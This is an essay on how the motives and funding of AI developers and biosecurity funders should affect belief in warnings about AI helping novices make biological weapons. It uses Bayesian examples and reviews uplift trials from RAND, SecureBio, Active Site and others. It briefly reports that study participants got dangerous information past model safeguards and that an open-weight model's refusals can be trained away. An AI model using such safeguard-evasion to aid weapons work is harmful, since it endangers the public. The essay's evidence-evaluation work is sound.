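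In the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. The listener thinks the geologist's claim is 90% likely to be true and the boy's 10%, which is sensible when the listener has no other evidence. If the boy then gave a detailed explanation, with references the listener could follow and check, his arrest record would hardly matter.

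Most warnings about AI and bioweapons contain both arguments and testimony. Amodei's claim that few people have both the skill and the desire to kill on a large scale is an argument, and anyone can assess it without trusting him. His summary of how much Claude helped in Anthropic's tests is testimony for anyone who has not seen the results. Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering gives some reason to doubt the testimony but is irrelevant to the argument.

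A motive is also relevant when someone uses the speaker's belief as evidence. People often reason that a chief executive would be unlikely to call his own product dangerous unless it were. Klement calls this "self-referential abduction", because it treats the truth of a belief as the best explanation of why someone holds it. If the executive gains from the warning, there is another explanation, and the inference is weaker. Klement uses the example of a man in a business suit walking into a convenience store to show how new information can undo a reasonable inference. You would expect him to buy something, but you would stop expecting that if you noticed he had a ski mask and a pistol.

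### How far a motive should move a belief

Cook (2011), in *Bad logic, but good statistics*, accepts that a claim from an unreliable source may be true but points out that it is less likely to be. He has in mind Bayes' rule, which describes how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. For a warning, the rule is:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

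The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above one raises belief in the claim, a ratio of one leaves it unchanged, and a ratio below one lowers it. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) use the ratio in *Argument Content and Argument Source* to explain why the same message should persuade us more from one speaker than from another.

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model gives novices serious help with biological weapons. Among 1,000 such models, she would expect 100 to be dangerous and 900 to be harmless. A disinterested expert who warns against 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would warn against 80 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. So 80 of the expert's 170 warnings would be correct, and after hearing one the senator should raise her estimate from 10% to 47%.

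Now suppose the warning comes from a company that gains from alarm. It warns about 95% of the dangerous models (95) and 80% of the harmless ones (720). Only 95 of its 815 warnings would be correct, so the senator should raise her estimate to just 12%.

If she had taken the company for a disinterested expert and then discovered its motive, her estimate would fall from 47% to 12%. She would only have lost a reason to believe in the danger, which would put her back near where she started, though the drop would feel like a refutation. The philosopher James Cargile, whom Lander University quotes, considers the essential mistake in the ad hominem fallacy to be treating evidence that a source is unreliable as evidence against the claim. Klement makes the same point with the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is right half the time, even though it is useless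 as a guide.

The table adds two other kinds of company to the example. All the figures are illustrative, and the senator always starts at 10%.

| Who might warn | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Her belief after a warning | Her belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2% |
| Company that gains from alarm | 95% | 80% | 12% | 3% |
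| Company that gains from reassurance | 30% | 2% | 63% | 7% |
| Company that hides real dangers and invents false ones | 60% | 80% | 8% | 18% |

The last row is the only one in which a warning lowers her belief below 10%. Klement would call such a company "anti-reliable", meaning that it is wrong more often than chance, and he thinks such sources are rare. An AI company might become anti-reliable by hiding real dangers, which could bring lawsuits or a ban, and warning of imaginary ones for cheap publicity. But it would have to know which dangers were real, and Anthropic would have been paying for misuse classifiers that it knew were pointless. A critic who wants to use Anthropic's motives as evidence that its models are safe has to argue for something like this, not just show that the company profits from fear.

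People can accept Bayes' rule and still disagree about the numbers. If the company that gains from alarm would raise a false alarm only 40% of the time, its warning should raise the senator's estimate to 21% instead of 12%. With the original false-alarm rate but a starting estimate of 50%, the warning would raise her estimate to 54%. To judge whether 10% or 50% was the right place to start, she needs evidence other than the company's motives, such as laboratory trials or the history of weapons programmes.

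She also has to decide what to do, and even a low probability may justify a precaution with few drawbacks. A 12% chance that a model could help someone start an epidemic might justify requiring DNA synthesis screening but not banning open-weight models.

Ordinary people seem able to reason roughly in this way. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that a source's reliability and an argument's content multiply each other's effect, so a trustworthy speaker adds more to a strong argument than to a weak one. *Because Hitler did it! quantitative tests of Bayesian argumentation using ad hominem* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) tested arguments that discredit an idea by associating it with Hitler. Across three experiments, people's judgments responded to the probabilities relevant under Bayes' rule. Neither study was about AI companies, whose interests are harder for an outsider to estimate.

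### What the public can check

A suspect motive matters least when outsiders can test the claim, as they can with the complaint about Claude Fable 5's filters or OpenAI's findings on gpt-oss. Once an independent group has repeated a result, the motive of the people who first reported it no longer matters. A result that nobody has checked still has to be taken partly on trust, even if anyone could check it. But the possibility of a check makes a company's claim somewhat more believable, because the company takes a risk if it publishes something false that its rivals can easily expose.

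Published studies often depend on choices that readers can't see, such as how many trials to run, whom to compare, how to score the answers and which results to release. Suppose a model gives no help, but each trial has a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. A company that runs five trials has a 23% chance of at least one such result. If it publishes only the most alarming trial, readers will see what looks like good evidence.

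If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting real help, an alarming result from a single honest trial should raise the senator's estimate from 10% to 64%. If she knew that the company had picked the most alarming of five trials, her estimate should rise only to 33%. That is still a substantial increase, so dismissing the study would be a mistake.

A company that wants a reassuring result can get one by running a trial with too few volunteers. If a trial has only a 20% chance of detecting real help and finds none, the senator's estimate should fall from 10% to about 9%. If the trial has an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 2%, though newspapers could report both results under the same headline.

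The company's motive gives readers a reason to ask how many trials it ran and how large they were. If the company published its plan in advance and then released every result, readers could answer those questions without guessing whether it is honest. The factory owners in the encyclopedia's example could similarly let an inspector choose when and where to measure the pollution.

A speaker's motive matters most when the data are secret, because readers can neither repeat the experiment nor examine how the researchers did it. They have only the testimony of people who say they have seen the results.

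### Withheld biological detail

Secrecy is harder to criticise in biology than in most fields, because a full account of how a model helped someone could itself help an attacker. In an online debate about AI and bioweapons in November 2023, an employee of SecureBio, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the work, said that researchers often had evidence they thought too dangerous to share. This might be, for example, a realistic way for a non-expert to produce a deadly virus. The employee said these researchers had based their views on both public and private evidence, so outsiders who read only the published papers could easily misjudge them. The employee also admitted that a researcher could misinterpret a secret example, and that secrecy would make the mistake harder for others to find.

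The critic who had started the debate agreed that this was true and unfortunate. But he said that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. He considered passing laws on that basis an extraordinary thing to ask of a democracy. He argued that such an organisation should make its published reasoning very clear, explain what evidence would prove it wrong, and pay trusted opponents to work with it. He also objected to researchers who go straight from an experiment that might show a risk to policy proposals in the same paper.

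The secrecy is poor evidence for either side, because an honest researcher with a frightening result and someone bluffing without a result would be about equally likely to withhold the details.

The demand for funding above reproach is too strict if taken literally. A few donors and companies pay for much of the research in this field, and a country that ignored every finding they had paid for might ignore a real danger. The critic's other demands are more reasonable, and researchers can meet most of them without revealing any biology. They can say how many people took part in a trial, what resources the comparison group had, how graders scored the work and how much difference the model made. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from these facts, so the risk of helping one does not justify withholding them.

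Someone still has to examine the dangerous part of the evidence. A government could give access to cleared scientists, including some who had publicly doubted the warnings. If a well-known sceptic changed her mind after reading it, her statement would be far more credible than another from the company, because she would have been unlikely to make it if the evidence were poor. She would also need permission to say publicly if she remained unconvinced, because otherwise her silence would be impossible to interpret.

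### Statements against interest

American courts usually exclude second-hand testimony, but they can make an exception when an unavailable witness said something so damaging to their own interests that a reasonable person would have said it only if they believed it. The table shows why such statements are valuable. A company that gains from reassurance rarely warns anyone, but when it does, the senator should raise her estimate to 63%, higher than if the disinterested expert had warned her. If a company that gains from alarm has tested a model and gives no warning, she should lower her estimate to 3%, almost as low as if the expert had given no warning.

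Statements about AI and bioweapons would be most informative when they went against the speaker's interests. For example, Meta might announce that it was cancelling an open-weight release because the model had helped novices too much, or Anthropic might announce that its latest model was no better than a textbook. Each company would presumably need strong evidence before saying so.

Klement's example of the politician shows the risk of relying on this too heavily. A statement against the speaker's interests is evidence of sincerity, but sincere people make mistakes, so it is good evidence of the truth only if the speaker was also in a position to know. Casagrande met both conditions when he told senators about RAND's reassuring early results, which didn't help his business and came from an experiment.

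Listeners can also easily mistake a speaker's interests. Anthropic's admissions that its safeguards had failed were awkward, for instance, but they also helped its case for vetting customers. Before treating an awkward admission as more credible, a listener should ask who else might welcome it.

### When rivals bring out the truth

Economists have studied when argument brings out the truth even though every speaker has an interest in the outcome. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) analyses what happens when interested parties try to influence a decision-maker with information she can verify. In this setting, often called a persuasion game, a party can withhold an unfavourable fact, but a lie would be detected.

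Milgrom and Roberts found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the issues and the parties' preferences may not need the parties to compete in order to learn the truth. Suppose a senator knows that a company has scored its model from 0 to 10 for biological danger and wants the model to look safe. A company with a score of 0 will publish it. The senator can then assume that any silent company scored at least 1, so a company with a 1 will publish too, to avoid looking worse than it is. The same reasoning applies to a 2, then a 3, and so on, until she can assume that any company that stays silent scored a 10.

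This reasoning fails if the senator doesn't know that the test exists or assumes that silence means a good result. It also fails if the company never ran the test, because then it has no score to hide. A law that required testing would therefore make silence more informative, even if it did not require developers to publish the results.

According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition between interested parties is not generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can greatly reduce how much she needs to know, because each party has a reason to reveal what the other would like to hide. In some other situations she needs both competition and a healthy scepticism.

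Anthropic and Meta seem well suited to check each other's claims about their models, but Anthropic can do so more easily. It can download an open-weight model from Meta, remove its safeguards and publish evidence that it is dangerous. Meta cannot do the same with Claude, so it would struggle to prove that Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's danger. Competition is therefore better at exposing understated danger in open-weight models than overstated danger in hosted ones. Giving independent testers access to hosted models without their safeguards would help to correct this. Both companies also want to impress investors, which makes them weaker checks on each other.

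Consulting more experts may not help when nobody can verify what they say. Thordal-Le Quement modelled a decision-maker who pays to consult experts one after another and can't tell which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage her from asking anyone else. She can end up worse off when more experts are available, when they are more trustworthy on average, or when consulting them becomes cheaper. A senator who can't see the evidence should therefore be careful about relying on a count of how many witnesses are worried.

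### A test for warnings and denials

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a set of questions that the philosopher Douglas Walton proposed for appeals to expert opinion. They include whether the person is really an expert in the subject and whether he was speaking in his professional capacity. With AI and bioweapons, the speaker usually passes, so a reader needs some further questions:

1. Could someone outside the organisation check this claim, and has anyone done so? If an independent group has confirmed it, forget about the motive.
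2. If the claim rests on a study, how many others did the organisation run, and could this one have come out the other way? A study that was bound to please its sponsor is hardly evidence at all.
3. If the data are secret, how likely is it that this speaker would say the same thing if it were false? If the answer is "about as likely as if it were true", return to what you believed before.
4. Has anyone who would prefer the opposite conclusion seen the same evidence and agreed?

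Suppose Anthropic says, without releasing any data, that its next model could help a novice make a weapon, and an open-weight developer says, also without data, that its own model could not. Neither claim passes the test, so a reader who thought such help was 10% likely before hearing them should still think it roughly 10% likely. She would be wrong to treat either company's financial interests as evidence that its claim is false.

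## Do findings on AI and bioweapons follow the money behind them?

Outsiders cannot see the private tests behind many warnings, but they can compare published studies with their sources of funding. In November 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn did this for one policy paper. *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn's essay on the forum LessWrong, accused Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving) of paying for research that could only give one answer.

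The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, argued in its policy paper *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models might be too dangerous to release with open weights, and gave biological weapons as one reason. 1a3orn followed every citation about biological risk in the paper to see what evidence supported the claims.

The essay set two conditions for good evidence that a model adds to the danger. The model must give people information they could not easily get from a search engine, a textbook or a video, and the lack of that information must be a real obstacle. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in materials and laboratory work, a model that removes the other 0.1% adds little to the danger.

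Some of the citations led to statements by OpenAI and Anthropic that gave conclusions without the data. 1a3orn considered these some evidence, but not enough to base laws on. Other citations led to two academic papers. One, an overview, called the risks "still largely speculative" and left open whether chatbots taught people more than search engines did. It cited the other paper, which Kevin Esvelt of MIT co-wrote about a classroom exercise.

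In that exercise, three groups of students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and got some worrying answers. No group looked for the same information with a search engine alone, so the exercise could not measure how much the chatbots helped. At least three other documents on AI risk cited it anyway. A newer study by SecureBio, in which participants used Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, also had no group that worked without a chatbot.

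1a3orn then traced funding to Open Philanthropy, which had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the classroom paper's authors worked, and $77,000 to the overview's author. It had also given at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which had cited the classroom exercise in a report. Helena, a think tank that had issued a statement on AI and biosecurity, had received half a million dollars. The essay put the total at tens of millions of dollars or more, but the sums it listed come to about $11 million, and most of that went to two groups that mainly study other risks from AI.

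The essay offered two explanations. In the first, Open Philanthropy sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous but, through an oversight, paid for experiments that could not answer the question. Policy groups then overstated the weak results without anyone meaning to mislead. In the second, the funder already wanted a ban, needed papers to cite in support of it, and "got what they paid for". 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie somewhere in between, and made the ending more tentative after readers objected.

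The essay's best argument does not depend on who provided the funding. The students would have collected alarming facts whether or not chatbots made those facts easier to find, so their results would have shown nothing about uplift even if the funder had no opinion.

### The replies

Several readers correctly objected that the policy paper had not called for a ban on existing models. The paper stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky and made no prediction about the next generation. It wanted developers to assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the difference between present and future models, but pointed to an earlier page that is in tension with the footnote, where the paper called it prudent to assume that the next generation might be capable enough for extreme risks.

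The SecureBio study did not propose a ban either. It recommended that anyone who released a model's weights be liable for catastrophes and carry insurance. 1a3orn thought hardly anyone would release a model on those terms. This may be true, but it is a guess about the price of insurance and doesn't affect the quality of the experiment.

One of that study's authors, writing in a personal capacity, agreed that without a group that could use only Google, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. This was the main criticism of the study, and the team had discussed adding such a group but decided against it. The author still expected future models to increase the risk, because a chatbot can act as a cheap expert tutor. The author also asked whether sceptics would bet on AI having almost no effect on drug research over the next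 three to ten years, which is a good question but doesn't depend on the experiment.

Other readers doubted that Open Philanthropy had ordered any conclusions. One had worked for 18 months at a research organisation it supported, and could recall only one project that had come from the funder. Open Philanthropy had also funded sceptical work. It supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher argued in a paper that developing a usable weapon is a much bigger obstacle than learning the basic science. Another paper it supported argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. These grants count against the idea that it funded only alarming work, but they do not show that both kinds of work got equal attention. 1a3orn searched for mentions of the institute's sceptical paper on two forums popular with people worried about AI, and on the institute's own website,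 and found none.

*Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a post sharing the essay on an effective altruism forum, endorsed the essay's criticism of the evidence but left out its accusation about funding. One reader complained that it was wrong to omit this. Another pointed out that RAND and Gryphon Scientific were already writing up an experiment that included the missing comparison.

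RAND published its results in January 2024, and ITIF soon pointed out that the chatbot had made no significant difference. RAND had received a great deal of money from Open Philanthropy, far more than SecureBio had, yet it ran the kind of experiment that 1a3orn wanted and got a result that suited open-weight developers. I think this is the best single piece of evidence against the less charitable explanation. It's weaker evidence about chatbots, because the experiment had only 15 teams, of several types, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

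### Later trials

RAND tested models from summer 2023, so its results are now out of date. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on their own at five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials but required skills needed to build a virus. About half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet. The rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without misuse classifiers.

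Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have hindered novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. People with models were also more likely to have completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

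Hong works at Active Site, a non-profit. The study's funders were the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers; Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Staff at six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, helped design and run the study. The funders had no authority over the design, but the forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. Kathleen Vogel, the critic of the "biotech revolution" model, was also on the board.

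Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people at a computer instead. The researchers work mainly at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers. Ten participants had no science background, and 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They answered hard biology questions or solved design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models working alone often did better still, so many participants got less out of them than they could have.

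A much smaller pilot study at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had pointed the same way. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never done such work. On the first attempt, three of the five with an OpenAI model finished the experiment, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26% of the time. The paper's totals after a second attempt do not add up, so the first-attempt results are more reliable.

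AI developers have published their own trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights asked non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had Amazon's model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and improved it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who wrote them. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

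Reflection AI released its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) in November with its first open-weight model. It describes a small trial in which neither Beam nor the Chinese model Kimi K3 gave material uplift. The company also reports that Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests, though users can train the refusals away.

The comparison should also include two papers that report no new trials, because people cite them as summaries of the evidence. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Aidan Peppin of Cohere and colleagues, many of them at universities, found much of the research speculative or methodologically weak and saw no immediate risk from the models available then. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that safety tests exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge and that models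 released in 2024 could already guide people through difficult laboratory work.

These are the studies from before 2025, whose results say little about current models:

| Study | Employers and known funders | Design and comparison | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise, 2023 | MIT and SecureBio; Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio | Students questioned chatbots; no comparison group | Worrying answers | Chatbots could widen access to dangerous germs |
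| RAND, 2024 | RAND; Open Philanthropy was a large donor | 15 teams planned attacks; some had only the internet | No significant difference | No measurable help from the "current generation" |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | 100 biologists and students; half had only the internet | Small gains, not significant | At most mild uplift |
| Meta, 2024 | Meta | Pairs planned a fictitious attack, with or without Llama 3 | No significant difference | No significant uplift |
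| Peppin and colleagues, 2024 | Cohere and several universities | Review of other studies | Much of the evidence was weak | No immediate risk from existing models |

These are the later ones:

| Study | Employers and known funders | Design and comparison | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trials, 2025 | Anthropic, which hired Deloitte to grade | Groups of 8 to 10 wrote plans; one had only the internet | Chance of success perhaps doubled or tripled | Enough concern to justify stricter safeguards |
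| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | SecureBio; Open Philanthropy was a donor | Models against expert virologists; no novices | OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts | Models can give expert help with laboratory problems |
| Brent and McKelvey, 2025 | RAND; Open Philanthropy was a large donor | Argument and model answers; no comparison group | Models gave capable guidance | Models already increase the risk |
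| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Los Alamos National Laboratory | 10 novices in a laboratory; five had only the internet | 3 of 5 finished with a model, 1 of 5 without | "Consistent with" uplift, but too small to prove it |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Active Site; Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and Packard Foundation | 153 novices in a laboratory; half had only the internet | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without | No substantial increase in completion, but a "modest" benefit |
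| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 novices at computers, with or without models | Accuracy of about 17% with models, 5% without | Models "substantially uplift novices" |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Non-experts planned attacks; some had only a search engine | No confirmed uplift in biology | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | Reflection AI | Small trial of Beam and Kimi K3 | No material uplift | No material uplift |

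### Do the results line up with the sponsors?

The conclusions at first appear to follow the money. Six of the 13 studies came from Anthropic or from organisations that Open Philanthropy supported, and five of those six were alarming. None of the three studies from companies that release model weights was alarming. If conclusions were unrelated to sponsors, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 5% of the time.

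However, the calculation treats the nine studies as independent, which they are not, since SecureBio staff worked on three of the five alarming ones. The pattern is also much weaker among the trials that measured uplift. Of the three on the worried side, Anthropic's and the one by Zhang and colleagues found uplift, but RAND's did not. Neither of the two trials from open-weight developers found any. Chance would produce that split 30% of the time, and Meta was testing a model from 2024, which would have been less helpful whoever had tested it.

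The task participants were given predicts the results better than the source of funding does. The two trials published in February 2026 used nearly the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and SecureBio staff co-wrote one and helped with the other. In the trial done at computers, people with models did several times better than people without them, but in the laboratory trial they finished no more often. In a review of the field that September, Chan and colleagues also called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed, and suggested that how much models help may depend on how much the user already knows.

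Sponsors can still influence the findings by choosing which tests to fund. A funder who pays only for tests on a screen will tend to see more uplift than one who pays for laboratory trials, even if every researcher is scrupulous. The funder may prefer screen tests simply because they cost far less than a trial that occupies 153 people for eight weeks. But whatever the reason, readers who see many more screen tests than laboratory trials will get an exaggerated idea of the danger.

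It's also hard to say which result some sponsors wanted. The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that have warned about bioweapons for years, so a finding of large uplift would have supported them. But these companies also want to sell their models with as few restrictions as possible, so a finding of no uplift would have suited them too. Critics who say that results follow the money should name each sponsor's preferred result before looking at the findings, because otherwise any finding will fit their claim.

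### Where the wording outruns the data

A researcher's hopes can influence a paper's conclusions more easily than its results. Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, not the share of right answers. Going from 5% to 17% makes people about 3.4 times as accurate, which is still impressive. The summary also says that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. The body of the paper says that this share gave no indication of difficulty, which is different from reporting that they had little.

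They also suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge in weapons development, though no one in their study did any laboratory work. They acknowledge that the effect in physical laboratories remains an open question. All of these slips make the danger look greater, as one would expect from an organisation whose mission is to prevent pandemics, but enthusiasm for that mission would explain them as well as money would.

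Sceptics stretch results too, as ITIF did with RAND's. Both sides could do the same with the paper by Hong and colleagues. A company that wants lighter rules can quote the 5.2% and 6.6%, and one that wants stricter rules can quote the factor of 1.4. Either quotation would be accurate but would omit how little the trial could rule out.

RAND published two papers less than 18 months apart that reached different conclusions, though Open Philanthropy was a large donor to RAND throughout. The earlier paper found no significant uplift. The later one had no comparison group, and its title said that the risk had increased. Both could be right, because models had improved in between. But a reader could not have predicted either conclusion from RAND's funding alone.

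### What drug trials show

Medical researchers have studied for decades whether findings follow funding, and they have far more data. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined studies comparing drug and device trials funded by manufacturers with trials funded by others. Manufacturers' trials were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also agreed with their own results less often than those of other trials.

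The sponsored trials were not generally worse on the usual measures of quality, such as how they assigned patients to groups, so the bias probably comes from other choices. A manufacturer can compare its drug with a weak rival or one given at too low a dose, choose a measure of success that favors its drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. An AI developer could similarly deny the comparison group access to textbooks, grade plans instead of laboratory work, or publish only some of its trials.

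Reviews can be more vulnerable to funders' influence than experiments, because the reviewer decides which studies to trust. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Among authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 13% of other authors. This gives readers reason to be warier of Peppin's review and of Brent and McKelvey's argument than of a controlled trial by the same employers. But Peppin's main criticism holds up, because a SecureBio researcher had already conceded much the same point.

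Thirteen studies are also too few to reliably detect a bias as large as the one in drug trials. For an 80% chance of detecting it, you would need roughly 200 studies from each kind of sponsor. The gap between the worried organisations and the open-weight companies is far wider than any Lundh found. Either money distorts this field much more than it distorts medicine, or something else explains part of the gap, such as worried people choosing to work at worried organisations. Drug trials also test the same molecule for years, whereas developers had already replaced most of the models in the laboratory trial by the time it came out in February 2026.

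### A trial that both sides would have to accept

A fair trial would start with a public plan, as Hong and colleagues' trial did. They later made some changes, including lowering the standard for success at one task, but they lowered it before they knew who had used a model, and they reported the change.

The trial would also need more people. If about 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a trial would need around 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The two groups in Hong had 76 and 77 people. Longer trials or simpler tasks would need fewer people because more of them would succeed.

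Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people and laboratories vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in this field, and that researchers should instead record in detail how people use the models and where they get stuck. Such records would help explain a result, but they leave researchers more freedom than a formal test does to decide what the result means. That freedom worries readers who suspect that funding influences findings. A trial can include both formal tests and detailed records.

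Mixed funding would help if no sponsor could stop publication. Anthropic, Meta, Coefficient Giving and a government could each pay a quarter of the cost and have no seat on any board that approves the paper. They want different answers, so none could easily steer the trial without another objecting. The Frontier Model Forum already pools money from several companies, but nearly all of them sell access to hosted models, so their interests vary less than one might expect from the number of members.

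The most useful change would be for opponents to run the trial together. A researcher from SecureBio and a sceptic such as Vogel could agree beforehand on the tasks, what the comparison group may use, and what each possible result would mean, and each could write down a prediction. For Hong's trial, experts and skilled forecasters predicted on average that 27% of people with models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. Both figures were far too high, which suggests that the experts had underestimated how hard laboratory work is for beginners.

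The opponents should also test people who are not beginners. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers than novices, and one danger it described was a disgruntled virologist with a doctorate and an AI model. Companies focus on novices partly because their own safety thresholds are defined around novices. A trial with trained biologists might show more uplift than Hong found, or it might show less because they already know much of what a model could tell them.

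Finally, the organisers would need to repeat the trial as models improve, with the same tasks and rules for the comparison group. Another group could start from the plan and analysis code that Hong's team has published. If a 2026 model helped novices no more than the 2025 models did, Anthropic would have to explain why its warnings had grown stronger, while Meta and Reflection AI would have to explain why their next models should be free to download if the new model helped much more.
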